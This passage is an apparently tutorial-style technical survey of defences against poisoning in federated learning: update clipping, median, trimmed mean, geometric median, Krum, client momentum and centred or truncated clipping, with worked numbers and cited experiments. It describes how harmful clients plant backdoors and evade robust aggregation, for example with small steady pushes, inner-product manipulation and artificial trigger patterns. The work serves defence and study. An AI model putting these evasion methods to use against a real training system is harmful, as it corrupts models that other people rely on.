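*RoFL* later reconciled the two results by testing both common and rare inputs. A suitable threshold stopped a single harmful update in both cases. When one harmful client took part in every round and the threshold was 1.5 times the median, backdoors on common inputs stayed below 10% success, while those on rare inputs reached 50% after 75 rounds on digits and 500 rounds on CIFAR-10. This matches the arithmetic above, since honest clients keep correcting the model on common inputs but have little data to correct it on rare ones.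 An attacker can also make a common input rare by adding an artificial pattern to it, which raised success by more than 85 percentage points on digits and 25 on CIFAR-10.

Even on common inputs, clipping fails once enough clients are harmful. In digit classification, the attack's success rate was near zero when up to 6.6% of the clients in a round were harmful, but exceeded 50% when 26.7% were. With that many harmful clients, an attacker can train on poisoned data and gains little from writing updates directly.

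The remaining disagreement is about how often an attacker can take part. *RoFL* argues that an attacker would need to control more than 1% of all clients to take part constantly, which in a large deployment means hundreds of thousands of devices. The attack in *DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) needed only one client, which could expect to take part in five of 50 rounds, and it succeeded 70–100% of the time in most tests against twelve defences. However, the server sampled a tenth of all clients each round, and a phone among millions would almost never be picked that often. Clipping is therefore weaker protection for a small group of organisations than for a large population of phones. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) still reasonably describes clipping as a partial defence against backdoors, and plans to test it as an alternative to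 Krum that needs less computation.

### Costs to honest clients and signs of a wrong threshold

A low threshold slows training by shortening every step. It also reduces the relative weight of clients that send long updates. If 90 clients send updates of length 1 in one direction, and ten clients with unusual data send updates of length 5 at right angles to it, the two groups contribute 0.9 and 0.5 to the average. Clipping at 1 leaves the first contribution unchanged and reduces the second to 0.1. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 halves both contributions, to 0.45 and 0.05. A higher learning rate can restore the speed but not the unusual clients' relative weight, so the model may fit their data poorly. Wang and colleagues measured this kind of unfairness for Krum and for added noise, but not for clipping. A variant called centred clipping measures each update's distance from a running estimate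 instead of from zero, so it preserves long updates on which clients agree but still shortens the unusual ones.

An operator can often recognise a bad threshold by plotting accuracy alongside the share of updates that exceed C:

| Setting | Training curve | Share of updates clipped |
|---|---|---|
| C too low | Accuracy rises smoothly but slowly, and may level off below a run without clipping | Close to 100% from the start |
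| C too high | Ordinary accuracy looks normal or drops suddenly after a harmful update; backdoor success may jump in one round | Close to zero |
| Fixed C that no longer fits | Early training looks healthy; backdoor success climbs late | Falls towards zero as honest updates shrink |
| C too high at the start, with noise in proportion to C | Accuracy barely moves from the first round | Close to zero until C adapts |

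In *RoFL*'s tests, thresholds of 0.1 on digits and 1.0 on CIFAR-10 slowed training unnecessarily, while 10 and 30 let backdoors through. Setting the threshold to 1.5 times the median gave values of 0.24 to 0.86 on digits and 1.96 to 2.81 on CIFAR-10. When the server adds noise in proportion to the threshold C, Andrew and colleagues advise starting low. A threshold that is too small corrects itself within a few dozen rounds, but one that is too large can swamp the model with noise before the threshold comes down.

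An operator can detect a clipping threshold C that is too loose to stop backdoors by tracking the attack success rate on rare inputs as well as common ones. Slow training can mean that C is too tight or that the learning rate is too low. If almost every update is being clipped, the operator can raise C for a short trial and see whether training speeds up, which would show that the threshold was the cause.

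## Replacing the average with a median or another robust centre

Clipping still lets harmful clients push the average a little in every round. A server that sees individual updates can instead replace the average with a robust centre, a point that depends mainly on where most of the updates lie. The most common choices are the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum.

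To see how they differ, suppose a model has two parameters and five clients, one of them harmful. The honest clients send (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 1) and (6, 5), whose mean is (3, 3). The harmful client sends (−30, 0), which moves the plain mean to (−3.6, 2.4).

### Coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean

The server computes the coordinate-wise median by taking the middle of the clients' values for each parameter separately. The values are −30, 1, 2, 3 and 6 for the first parameter and 0, 1, 2, 4 and 5 for the second, so both medians are 2. The result, (2, 2), is an update that no client sent. The computing time is proportional to dn, where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of clients, as it is for plain averaging.

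The trimmed mean also treats each parameter separately, averaging the n − 2f values that remain after trimming. With f = 1, these are 1, 2 and 3 for the first parameter and 1, 2 and 4 for the second, which gives (2, 2.33). Sorting raises the computing time to about dn log n.

If at most f clients are harmful, every value left after trimming lies within the range of the honest values. A harmful value above all the honest ones could remain only if trimming had dropped f even larger values. Those would also have to be harmful, making f + 1 harmful clients, which exceeds the assumed maximum. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) uses this bound on the remaining values in its proofs.

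Within that range, a client can still influence the result. *Dangerous Liaisons of Convex Learning and Non-Affine Aggregation* (2026) shows that changing one client's value moves the trimmed mean by at most 1/(n − 2f) of the change. With 20 clients and f = 4, this is 1/12, compared with 1/20 for the plain mean. Trimming gives each remaining value more weight, which is one reason not to set f higher than necessary.

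*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) compared the median and the trimmed mean for clients whose data come from the same distribution. The trimmed mean's error shrinks at essentially the best possible rate as the amount of data grows. The median's guarantee needs weaker assumptions but has an extra error term, inversely proportional to the number of examples per client. With 1,000 clients holding 100 examples each, ordinary sampling error is about 0.003 and the extra term is 0.01, ignoring constants. The median is therefore less attractive when each client has little data.

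Both rules can also discard updates from a minority of clients. Suppose a parameter affects only one rare word, so clients that never use the word send zero for it. If fewer than half the clients use the word, the median is zero and the parameter doesn't change. A trimmed mean with f = 4 also leaves the parameter unchanged when four or fewer clients use the word.

### Geometric median

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, measured across all parameters at once. With a single parameter, it is the ordinary median. Moving an update farther away in the same direction does not increase its influence, so the result would barely change if the harmful client sent (−3,000,000, 0) instead of (−30, 0).

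No simple formula gives the geometric median, but a method that Weiszfeld published in 1937 approaches it by repeated averaging. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, adapted the method under the name RFA. The server starts from an estimate z and gives each update u the weight

p / max(ν, distance from z to u)

where p is the client's share of the training data and ν (nu) is a small positive constant. The weighted average of the updates becomes the new z, and the server repeats the procedure. Updates far from z get little weight.

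In the example, with equal p and the plain mean as the starting point, z moves from (−3.60, 2.40) to (0.71, 2.62), then (1.43, 2.46), then (1.52, 2.44). The exact geometric median is about (1.64, 2.53). The harmful client has 20% of the weight in the plain mean, 6% in the first pass and about 1% in each of the next two. Pillutla and colleagues found that three to five passes approximate the median well, and used three in their main experiments. Each pass takes little more work than computing an average.

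The constant ν prevents division by zero. In Weiszfeld's original version, the weight is p divided by the distance, which is undefined if z lands exactly on an update. If z lands very close to one, the weight becomes so large that rounding errors can spoil the calculation. *FedReFT* (2025), which uses the geometric median in federated fine-tuning, states that the original method converges provided z never lands on an update. Pillutla and colleagues set ν to 0.000001, so no weight can exceed a million times p. The smoothing changes the average distance being minimised by at most ν/2.

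Even with smoothing, the server shouldn't start from a client's update. If z started at the honest update (1, 2), that update would have nearly all the weight, and three passes would move z by only a few millionths.

RFA needs only a weighted average in each pass, so it works with secure aggregation, which otherwise rules out medians. The clients compute their own weights, and the server sees only the sums. Three passes take three times the communication of plain averaging. The server has to trust clients to follow the procedure, so RFA protects against clients that poison their data or updates, but not against clients that lie about their weights during aggregation. Pillutla and colleagues state that no method built from repeated secure averages can withstand such clients. A server that sees the individual updates can avoid the problem by computing the weights itself.

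The geometric median doesn't require a value for f. It withstands harmful clients as long as they hold less than half the total weight, which is another reason to prefer equal weights over self-reported data sizes.

*RoPoLL* (2026), which combines scores from a panel of language models acting as judges, uses the geometric median partly because it needs no estimate of how many judges are corrupted. Another reason is that a coordinate-wise median handles each score separately, so it can't detect a set of scores that is abnormal in combination when each score is within the usual range.

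### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum returns the single client update with the lowest score. To score the updates, the server computes the squared distance between every pair, then adds up each update's n − f − 2 smallest distances to the others.

In the example, each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The update (1, 2) is at squared distance 5 from both (2, 4) and (3, 1), so it scores 10. The other honest updates score 15, 15 and 42, and the harmful one scores over 2,000. Krum returns (1, 2) because it has the lowest score.

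Krum scores each update using only its nearest neighbours, which prevents a form of collusion that Blanchard and colleagues describe. Suppose eight honest clients send 1, while two harmful clients send 100 and 892. The update at 892 pulls the mean of all ten to 100, the value the other harmful client sent. If the server added up squared distances to all the other updates and selected the lowest score, it would choose the update at 100, which scores 705,672, over an honest update, which scores 803,682. With f = 2, Krum counts only six neighbours, so the honest updates score 0 and the one at 100 scores 58,806.

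Krum requires a lot of computation in large rounds because it compares every pair of client updates. There are 1,225 pairs for 50 clients and 499,500 for 1,000 clients, and each comparison computes a distance over all d parameters.

The original Krum requires n > 2f + 2. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) analyses a version that counts one more neighbour and tolerates any f below n/2. In the example, this version returns (2, 4) instead of (1, 2). Implementers should therefore check which version a guarantee covers.

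Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores. With m = 4, it would average the four honest updates in the example and recover (3, 3) exactly. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) cites several comparisons in which Multi-Krum was more robust than Krum and trained models faster.

Krum returns a single client's update, and *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) proves that any rule that does this can fail if different clients have faults in different parameters. If ten clients each have one corrupted parameter, and no two share the same one, every update is partly corrupt. Each parameter still has nine correct values out of ten, so the coordinate-wise median works.

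### Measuring robustness with kappa

The robustness coefficient κ makes it possible to compare the rules. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, call a rule (f, κ)-robust if

squared distance from the result to the honest mean ≤ κ × honest variance

for any n updates and any choice of n − f of them as the honest ones. The honest variance is the average squared distance of the honest updates from their own mean. The condition has to hold for every choice because the server doesn't know which clients are honest.

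In the example, the honest variance is 6. The table shows each rule's squared error divided by that variance.

| Rule | Result | Squared error / honest variance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | (−3.6, 2.4) | 7.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (2, 2) | 0.33 |
| Trimmed mean | (2, 2.33) | 0.24 |
| Geometric median | (1.64, 2.53) | 0.34 |
| Krum | (1, 2) | 0.83 |

A rule's κ must be at least as large as this ratio for every possible set of updates. Plain averaging has no finite κ. If the harmful client sends (−300, 0), the ratio for the mean rises to 612, and with (−3,000, 0) it rises to about 60,000. The honest variance remains 6, so no fixed multiple of it can bound the error.

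No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), which is the earlier floor for an operator who plans for exactly the right number of harmful clients. Suppose 16 of 20 clients send 0, four send 1, and f is 4. If the 16 zeros are honest, the honest variance is zero, and a rule with finite κ must return exactly 0. But the server would receive the same numbers if the four ones were honest and four of the zeros were harmful, so the rule must return 0 in that case too. The honest mean would then be 0.25 and the honest variance 0.1875, so the squared error of 0.0625 would be a third of the variance, which equals f/(n − 2f).

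The bound f/(n − 2f) grows without limit as f approaches half of n. The breakdown point, the fraction of harmful clients at which the error is no longer bounded, therefore cannot exceed one half. All four rules can reach one half, provided Krum uses the extra neighbour.

Allouah and colleagues proved the following values of κ, where r = f/(n − 2f). They also gave the amount of computation required, where ε is the accuracy of the geometric median.

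| Rule | κ, ignoring constants | For n = 20, f = 4 | Same, with constants | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any rule | r | 0.33 | 0.33 | – |
| Trimmed mean | r(1 + r) | 0.44 | 2.67 | dn log n |
| Krum | 1 + r | 1.33 | 8.00 | dn² |
| Geometric median | (1 + r)² | 1.78 | 7.11 | dn + d/ε² |
| Coordinate-wise median | (1 + r)² | 1.78 | 7.11 | dn |

The constants are 6 for the trimmed mean and Krum, and 4 for both medians. Krum's value is lower than the medians' if the constants are ignored, but with them it is lower only when more than a quarter of the clients are harmful. With constants included, the trimmed mean has the lowest value until a third of the clients are harmful, beyond which Krum's is lower.

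These values are upper limits on the worst case, so a lower number may only reflect a better proof. Bareilles and colleagues showed that the earlier constants for Krum were too high. At n = 20 and f = 4, they place its true worst case between 1.29 and 7.77, and that of Multi-Krum with m = 16 between 1.33 and 4.43. The exact values for the medians and the trimmed mean are still unknown, so the ranking of Krum and the medians isn't settled.

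The trimmed mean has a clearer advantage when few clients are harmful. Suppose ten honest clients send −1, ten send +1, and a single harmful client sends +1. The honest values have mean 0 and variance 1. The harmful client moves the median to +1, a squared error of 1. The geometric median and Krum also return +1. A trimmed mean with f = 1 drops one value at each end and returns 1/19, or about 0.05. Allouah and colleagues use examples like this to prove that κ can't fall below 1/3 for Krum or either median, however small the harmful share. For the trimmed mean, κ approaches zero as the harmful share does.

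Some newer rules give distant updates no weight. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes repeatedly moving the estimate towards the updates within a certain radius and ignoring the rest. In its two-parameter illustration, nine of 19 clients sent harmful updates around (10, 10), while the honest clients' updates were centred on (0, 0). The estimate moved towards the honest mean, whereas a rule that only limited the pull of distant updates settled away from it.

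The radius is hard to choose. The one used in the proof depends on the variance of the honest updates and on the distance to their mean, which the server has to estimate. If a fifth of clients are harmful, that radius is at least twice the square root of the variance, so a harmful update just inside it still counts in full.

### Large models allow large errors

The formulas for κ don't contain d, but the allowed error still depends on model size because the honest variance is a sum over all parameters. If honest clients typically differ from their mean by 0.001 in each of a million parameters, the variance is 1, and a κ of 1 allows an error of length 1.

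Other definitions show this dependence on the number of parameters, d. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) uses plain distances instead of squared ones. Its bound for the coordinate-wise median has an extra factor of √d, but its bound for the geometric median does not. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* bounds the variance in each direction instead of the total variance. By that measure, the errors of the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean can be √d times larger than those of the best methods, which is 1,000 times larger for a million parameters. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) describes the coordinate-wise rules as simple, fast and good in low dimensions, but not optimal as d grows.

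### Why closeness to the honest mean is not enough

An aggregate can be close to the honest mean and still point in the opposite direction. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) gives an example with one parameter. Three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two harmful clients send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, so the model moves in the wrong direction. The median still meets its guarantee, because its squared error is only 1.5 times the honest variance and the proven κ for two harmful clients out of five is 36.

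Attacks that exploit this gap are called inner-product manipulation. The attacker tries to make the inner product of the aggregate and the honest mean negative, so that the two vectors point in broadly opposite directions. Harmful clients send updates that oppose the honest mean, with lengths chosen to suit the aggregation rule. Long updates shift the median's middle position to an extreme honest value. If the rule is Krum, short updates can lie close enough to the others to get the lowest score.

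Xie and colleagues demonstrated this on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, of which 12 were harmful in the test of the median and 11 in the test of Krum. Their proofs also assume that nearly half the clients are harmful. This is far more than seems realistic for large deployments, but the underlying problem doesn't require so many harmful clients.

The direction is safe if the error is shorter than the honest mean itself, which holds whenever

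κ × honest variance < squared length of the honest mean

Suppose the honest mean has length 1 and the honest spread is 4, so the variance is 16. The condition then requires κ to be below 1/16. Every rule has a κ of at least f/(n − 2f), so no rule can meet the condition if more than about 5.6% of clients are harmful. With the constants proved for the trimmed mean, the limit is about 1%.

Blanchard and colleagues recognised the problem and built a demanding condition on direction into their guarantee for Krum. With 20 clients and f = 4, the true gradient must be more than 9.5 times as long as the typical noise in an honest client's gradient.

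A more sophisticated rule can't remove the problem. Suppose 12 honest clients send −0.1, four honest clients send +0.9, and four harmful clients simply copy the honest majority. The honest mean is +0.15. But because 16 of the 20 clients send exactly −0.1, any rule with a finite κ for f = 4 must return −0.1, which has the opposite sign to the honest mean.

The risk grows during training. As the model approaches a good solution, the mean of the honest updates shrinks towards zero, but the updates still vary because gradients are noisy and clients hold different data. A defence can therefore work well early and fail near the end. An operator can check for this in a trial run with trusted clients by recording the length of the mean update and the spread around it in each round. If the spread grows relative to the mean, the server needs to reduce the spread before aggregating, for example by averaging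 each client's updates over time or mixing similar updates.

### Choosing a rule

The trimmed mean is a sensible default if the server sees individual updates and the operator has a reasonable estimate of f. It has the best proven κ for realistic values of f, needs little computation and uses most of the updates. Its main weakness is that it offers no protection if the number of harmful clients exceeds the chosen f.

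The coordinate-wise median suits an operator who has no good estimate of f but can expect clients to have similar data and plenty of it. It also suits cases where the main concern is scattered faults, such as corrupted numbers in otherwise honest updates.

The geometric median is the natural choice with secure aggregation if clients can be trusted to compute their weights correctly. It is also worth considering when f is unknown and each parameter of a harmful update may look normal on its own.

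Krum is harder to justify because it keeps only one update and so loses the benefit of averaging out the noise in honest updates. In the comparison on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, it reached little more than half the accuracy of the plain mean. Multi-Krum avoids most of this loss and is a reasonable option for a few dozen organisations, where the pairwise distances are quick to compute. It still needs a value for f, and with thousands of clients per round the trimmed mean takes much less computation.

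## Averaging each client's updates over time

An aggregation rule that uses only one round of updates at a time has to tolerate both the random noise in honest updates and the differences due to heterogeneity, so harmful clients can push the model a little without standing out. The noise changes from round to round, so averaging each client's updates over time removes most of it and makes small harmful pushes easier to detect.

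### A small push in every round

Suppose a fifth of a large number of clients are harmful and the model has one parameter. Honest updates have a mean of +0.25 and a standard deviation of 1, due entirely to random sampling. The harmful clients all send −0.75, one standard deviation below the honest mean. About one honest update in six is even lower, so the harmful values are not extreme. The plain mean falls to +0.05, the median to about −0.07, and a trimmed mean that drops a fifth of the values at each end to about −0.06. Both robust rules therefore move the model in the wrong direction, while the plain mean still moves it slowly in the right one.

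Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, measured the damage such pushes can do. They trained a CIFAR-10 model on 51 clients with similar data, about 20% of them harmful, and shifted each parameter of the harmful updates by one standard deviation. The attacker did not need to see the honest updates. The model reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. The attack cut this by 28% under plain averaging, 45% under a variant of the trimmed mean and 66% under Krum. These must be relative cuts, since the original accuracy was below 66%, so Krum ended near 20%. Krum did worst because it can select a harmful update, and it lost a third of its accuracy even when only 5% of clients were harmful.

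Attackers could also plant backdoors with smaller shifts. When 24% of clients were malicious, a CIFAR-10 model gave the attacker's answer on more than 80% of marked images under each robust rule, compared with 7% under plain averaging. Baruch and colleagues still don't recommend plain averaging, because a single large update can ruin the model.

### Why a rule must remember who sent what

All the defences in those tests treated each round separately. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2021) that this is a basic weakness. Their theorem covers any method whose result doesn't change when the updates are shuffled among the clients within each round, including the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum.

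Two situations show why such methods fail. In the first, 100 honest clients each have a one-in-ten chance of sending 10 in any round and otherwise send 0, so the correct answer is 1. In the second, 80 honest clients always send 0, while 20 harmful clients coordinate to send a similarly varying number of 10s, ten on average, so the correct answer is 0. In both situations, the server receives about ten 10s and ninety 0s per round. A rule that ignores who sent them must give the same answer in both, so it is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them every round.

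Averaging each client's updates over many rounds distinguishes the two situations. In the first, every client averages about 1. In the second, 80 clients average 0 and the other 20 average about 5.

For methods that ignore identity, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the attacker can keep the final loss above its minimum by at least an amount proportional to

(f/n) × σ² / μ

where σ² is the variance of the random noise and μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. More rounds of training don't remove this error.

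The theorem also applies to a server that averages its aggregates over time, as in the running total that Hsu and colleagues used against heterogeneity. The server merges the clients' updates before averaging over time, so it can't distinguish a client that pushes steadily in one direction from one that varies at random. Xu and colleagues apply momentum this way for Gboard, where it helps the model learn but doesn't protect against a steady push.

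Averaging each client's updates over time helps only if the same clients stay harmful. If the attacker could control a different group in each round, no method would converge to the right answer. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance to prevent clients from changing identity.

### Client momentum

With client momentum, each client keeps a running average m of its gradients and sends that instead of its latest gradient g:

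new m = β × old m + (1 − β) × g

The constant β (beta) lies between 0 and 1, and a larger value gives past gradients more weight. If the noise in successive gradients is independent, its variance in the average m settles at (1 − β)/(1 + β) of the original. At β = 0.9 this is 0.1/1.9, or about 5%, so the standard deviation falls to about 23% of its original value.

In the first example, averaging would reduce the standard deviation from 1 to 0.23. It doesn't weaken the harmful clients' push, because that push is the same every round. If they keep pushing by 1, they will be more than four standard deviations from the honest mean, so to stay as well hidden as before, they must push about a quarter as hard. Whatever they send, they can lower the median by only about 0.07 instead of 0.32, so the median stays at +0.18 or above.

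Momentum doesn't reduce differences due to heterogeneity. A hospital that treats mostly children sends unusual gradients in every round, so its running average is unusual too. The table uses a noise variance of 4 and a heterogeneity variance of 1. It also shows how many rounds m takes to reach 90% of its full size, starting from zero.

| β | Standard deviation of the noise | Standard deviation including heterogeneity | Rounds to 90% |
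|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.24 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 1.10 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 1.01 | 230 |

At β = 0.9, an attacker's room to hide shrinks by a factor of about two in this case, rather than four. Raising β to 0.99 shrinks it only a little further and makes m depend heavily on gradients from older versions of the model.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that client momentum with a suitable robust rule removes the lasting error if all clients' data come from the same distribution. After T rounds, the average squared length of the true gradient, which is zero at a solution, shrinks roughly in proportion to

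√( (σ²/T) × (1/n + f/n) )

With 100 clients, the second bracket is 0.01 if none are harmful and 0.06 if five are, so reaching the same accuracy with five harmful clients takes about six times as many rounds, ignoring constants. When clients' data differ, part of the error remains no matter how long training lasts.

In CIFAR-10 tests with 25 clients, five were harmful, or 11 in the inner-product manipulation attack. Momentum generally made training faster and more accurate under every aggregation rule. It helped most clearly against inner-product manipulation and against attacks that push the model in small, steady steps.

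Some software computes m as g + β × old m, without the factor 1 − β. At β = 0.9 this makes m ten times as large, so an operator who switches between the two forms must change the learning rate and any clipping threshold to match.

### Centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues combine momentum with a new aggregation rule. Centred clipping limits each update's distance from v, the server's current estimate of the right answer, instead of its length:

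new v = v + average over all updates u of [ (u − v) × min(1, τ / length of (u − v)) ]

Here τ (tau) is the clipping radius. The server first sets v to the previous round's aggregate, and it can repeat the calculation with the new v.

In the five-client example from the comparison of robust centres, the honest clients send (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 1) and (6, 5), with a mean of (3, 3), and the harmful one sends (−30, 0). Suppose the last aggregate was (2, 3) and the clipping threshold τ is 5. All four honest updates are within 5 of the last aggregate, so clipping leaves them unchanged. The harmful update is 32 away, and clipping shortens that distance to 5. The first pass gives (1.80, 2.91), and further passes settle near (1.75, 2.89). A harmful update a thousand times as long would give almost the same result.

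One pass takes about as much computation as a plain average, and it was usually enough in the experiments because the previous aggregate is a good starting point. Like ordinary clipping, the rule can also work with secure aggregation if the clients clip their own updates.

The original guarantee holds only when at most 10% of clients are harmful. It bounds the squared error at 4,000 × (f/n) × ρ², where f/n is the fraction of harmful clients and ρ² limits the average squared distance between two honest updates. With 5% of clients harmful, the bound is 200ρ², which is too loose to be useful in practice. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to find the best constants.

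Centred clipping with momentum gave the best accuracy in nearly all the CIFAR-10 tests. Against attacks that made small, steady changes to the updates, its accuracy was close to that of training without an attack. Without momentum, it lost accuracy under these attacks, as the other aggregation rules did.

Centred clipping also did well in a test with no harmful clients, on an unbalanced set of handwritten digits. Each class was half as common as the one before, and each of the 16 clients computed its gradient from a single image. The median, the geometric median and Krum learned only the two most common classes, which limited them to 75% accuracy. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean learned the rarer classes too.

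### The bias that clipping leaves

In the five-client example, centred clipping settles 1.25 away from the honest mean. The harmful client pulls with a strength of 5 in every pass, and the four honest clients balance it only when they are on average 5/4 = 1.25 away from the estimate.

In July 2026 Wang and colleagues, whose rule for ignoring distant updates was described earlier, analysed this bias in general. They proved that centred clipping is equivalent to finding the point that minimises the total Huber loss. Huber loss grows with the square of an update's distance up to τ, and linearly beyond that. Its slope for each update is the clipped difference, so the total is lowest exactly where the clipped differences sum to zero. A server that makes a single pass takes one step towards that point.

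If the harmful updates are far away and all pull in the same direction, and no honest update is clipped, the squared bias is

f / (n − 2f) × honest variance

for the radius that Wang and colleagues use in their proof. With 10% of clients harmful, the bias is 0.35 times the honest spread, and with 20% it is 0.58 times. Doubling the differences between honest clients doubles the bias. The harmful clients can also pull the same way in every round, so the errors add up.

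This fraction equals the lower bound on κ for any aggregation rule, so in this case centred clipping is no worse than the best possible worst-case guarantee. However, the bound comes from cases where harmful updates look just like honest ones. A rule can do much better when harmful updates are obviously far from the honest ones, because it can ignore them.

### Dropping distant updates

The truncated-quadratic rule replaces Huber loss with a loss that stops growing at distance τ, so updates farther than τ from the current estimate have no influence on it. In the five-client example, with the same starting point and radius, the estimate moves from (2, 3) to (2.8, 3), then to (2.96, 3), and converges to the mean of the honest clients' updates, (3, 3).

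In their illustration with nine harmful clients among 19, Wang and colleagues also started the Huber rule at the honest mean, and it still moved away. The truncated rule reached the honest mean even from the average of all 19 updates. That starting point leaves little margin, because it lies about 6.7 from the centre of the honest group and 7.4 from the harmful group, and the radius from their theorem is just over 7.

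Wang and colleagues set the radius in practice by estimating the honest mean with the coordinate-wise median, and the spread of each parameter with the median distance from that median. On handwritten digits, the estimated radius worked about as well as the true one.

They compared the rules under six attacks, using client momentum throughout. The table gives accuracy in per cent with seven of 20 clients harmful on digits and four of 25 on CIFAR-10. They sorted half of the digits and 40% of the CIFAR-10 images by label before dividing them among the clients, so the clients' data differed considerably.

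| Rule | Digits, small steady push | Digits, worst of six attacks | CIFAR-10, small steady push | CIFAR-10, worst of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 90.4 | 9.5 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 91.2 | 31.7 | 66.7 | 46.8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 91.9 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 51.2 |
| Huber (centred clipping) | 94.3 | 9.8 | 70.7 | 42.2 |
| Truncated-quadratic | 91.5 | 91.5 | 69.1 | 68.2 |

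(The worst cases are the lowest scores under any single attack. The paper's own summary column gives a higher figure for the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10.)

The truncated rule had by far the best worst-case performance, and Wang and colleagues also report better robustness on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. It performed almost as well when they set f to nearly half the clients, regardless of how many were actually malicious, whereas the trimmed mean and Krum sometimes did badly. The Huber rule was better against small, steady pushes, which stay inside the radius and so count in full under both rules.

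The choice of attacks probably favoured the truncated rule. Wang and colleagues enlarged the inner-product attack so that its updates were longer than honest ones, which makes them easy to drop. None of the six attacks was designed specifically to place updates just inside the radius. Their proof gives both rules the same κ, so it doesn't show an advantage for the truncated rule. With 20 clients, four of them harmful, κ is 4.0, compared with 2.67 for the trimmed mean.

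### What dropping does to unusual honest clients

Suppose 18 clients send 0, two send 10, and the radius is 6. The truncated rule drops the two distant updates and returns 0, while centred clipping returns 0.67. If the two clients are harmful, the correct answer is 0. If they are honest hospitals with unusual patients, the correct answer is the mean of all 20 updates, which is 1, so clipping keeps two thirds of their influence while the truncated rule removes all of it.

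The radius in the proof limits this loss, because at most f honest updates can lie outside the radius when the estimate is at the honest mean. With f set to 4 among 20 clients, the rule can still drop a quarter of the 16 honest ones. Raising f as a precaution shrinks the radius and can exclude more honest clients, even if overall accuracy barely changes.

Momentum makes the exclusion more persistent. Without momentum, random noise would occasionally bring an unusual client's update inside the radius, but the client's running average stays in nearly the same place, so the server may drop it in every round. An operator who uses the truncated rule should record how often it drops each client and test the model separately on data like that of the clients it drops most. Centred clipping is safer when those clients matter.

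### Phones that rarely return

Client momentum suits organisations that take part in every round. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes phones, by contrast, as "stateless", since each will probably take part in a task only once. A phone's first running average is its first gradient multiplied by 1 − β, which doesn't reduce the noise relative to the gradient's size.

Phones rarely return during Gboard training. When Xu and colleagues trained a US English model for 2,800 rounds, each phone took part at most seven times, with its turns at least 371 rounds apart. Averaging seven gradients would at best reduce the standard deviation of the noise to 38% of that in a single gradient, and the oldest gradient would come from a model more than 2,200 rounds out of date. *Federated Reconstruction* (2021) warns that information stored on clients between rounds goes stale and makes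 the model worse.

Operators have a reason to make phones return even less often, because a phone that contributes less often needs less added noise to protect its user's privacy. For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, Daly and colleagues reduced each phone's maximum number of contributions from eight to three, spaced at least 1,822 rounds apart.

One solution, from Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada's *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025), is for the server to store the latest momentum from every client and apply the robust rule to all of these vectors, including those from clients absent from the round. Harmful clients then never outnumber honest ones in the aggregation, even if they do among the clients sampled. The server also shrinks every stored vector slightly in each round. If a client has a 10% chance of taking part and β would normally be 0.9, its vector shrinks by 1% a round,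 or about 10% between its updates.

Otsuka and colleagues tested this with 25 clients, five of them harmful, each with a 10% chance of taking part in a round. Harmful clients outnumber honest ones in about 7% of rounds. On CIFAR-10, methods that used only the sampled clients collapsed within the first pass through the data, while the stored momentum kept training stable and gave the best accuracy in most settings. It did poorly with some aggregation rules. The theory also allows a far smaller share of harmful clients than the test included. In one example with the same participation rate, fewer than 0.2% of clients can be harmful, although a larger β relaxes the limit.

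The method would be hard to use for a phone keyboard such as Gboard. Storing one vector for each of the roughly 13 million phones used for its US English model would take at least 125 terabytes, even at the size of the smallest Gboard model that Xu and colleagues describe. Most of the vectors would be empty or badly out of date, and the method wouldn't work with secure aggregation.

In *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (2023), Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues instead clip the differences between successive gradients. These differences are small when the model changes slowly, so the server can set a tight limit on them. This bounds the damage even if every client in a round is harmful. Otsuka and colleagues object that the version with a proof needs very large batches of data or the full gradient. In their tests, a version with momentum was less accurate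 than their own method.

For phones, the simplest substitute for momentum is to take more local steps, or use more data for each step, within a single visit.

### Comparing clients with a forecast of the model

The server can also use the history of the global model, which is available even if no client takes part in more than one round. *Shielding Federated Learning* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2022) proposes Robust-FL, which predicts the next global model and discards clients whose models are far from the prediction.

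The prediction uses exponential smoothing, a standard forecasting method. After each round the server updates two running averages of the global model w:

s₁ = α × w + (1 − α) × old s₁

s₂ = α × s₁ + (1 − α) × old s₂

The smoothing factor α is unrelated to the alpha that controls heterogeneity. The gap between the two averages shows how fast the model is moving, and the server predicts

next w = 2s₁ − s₂ + α/(1 − α) × (s₁ − s₂)

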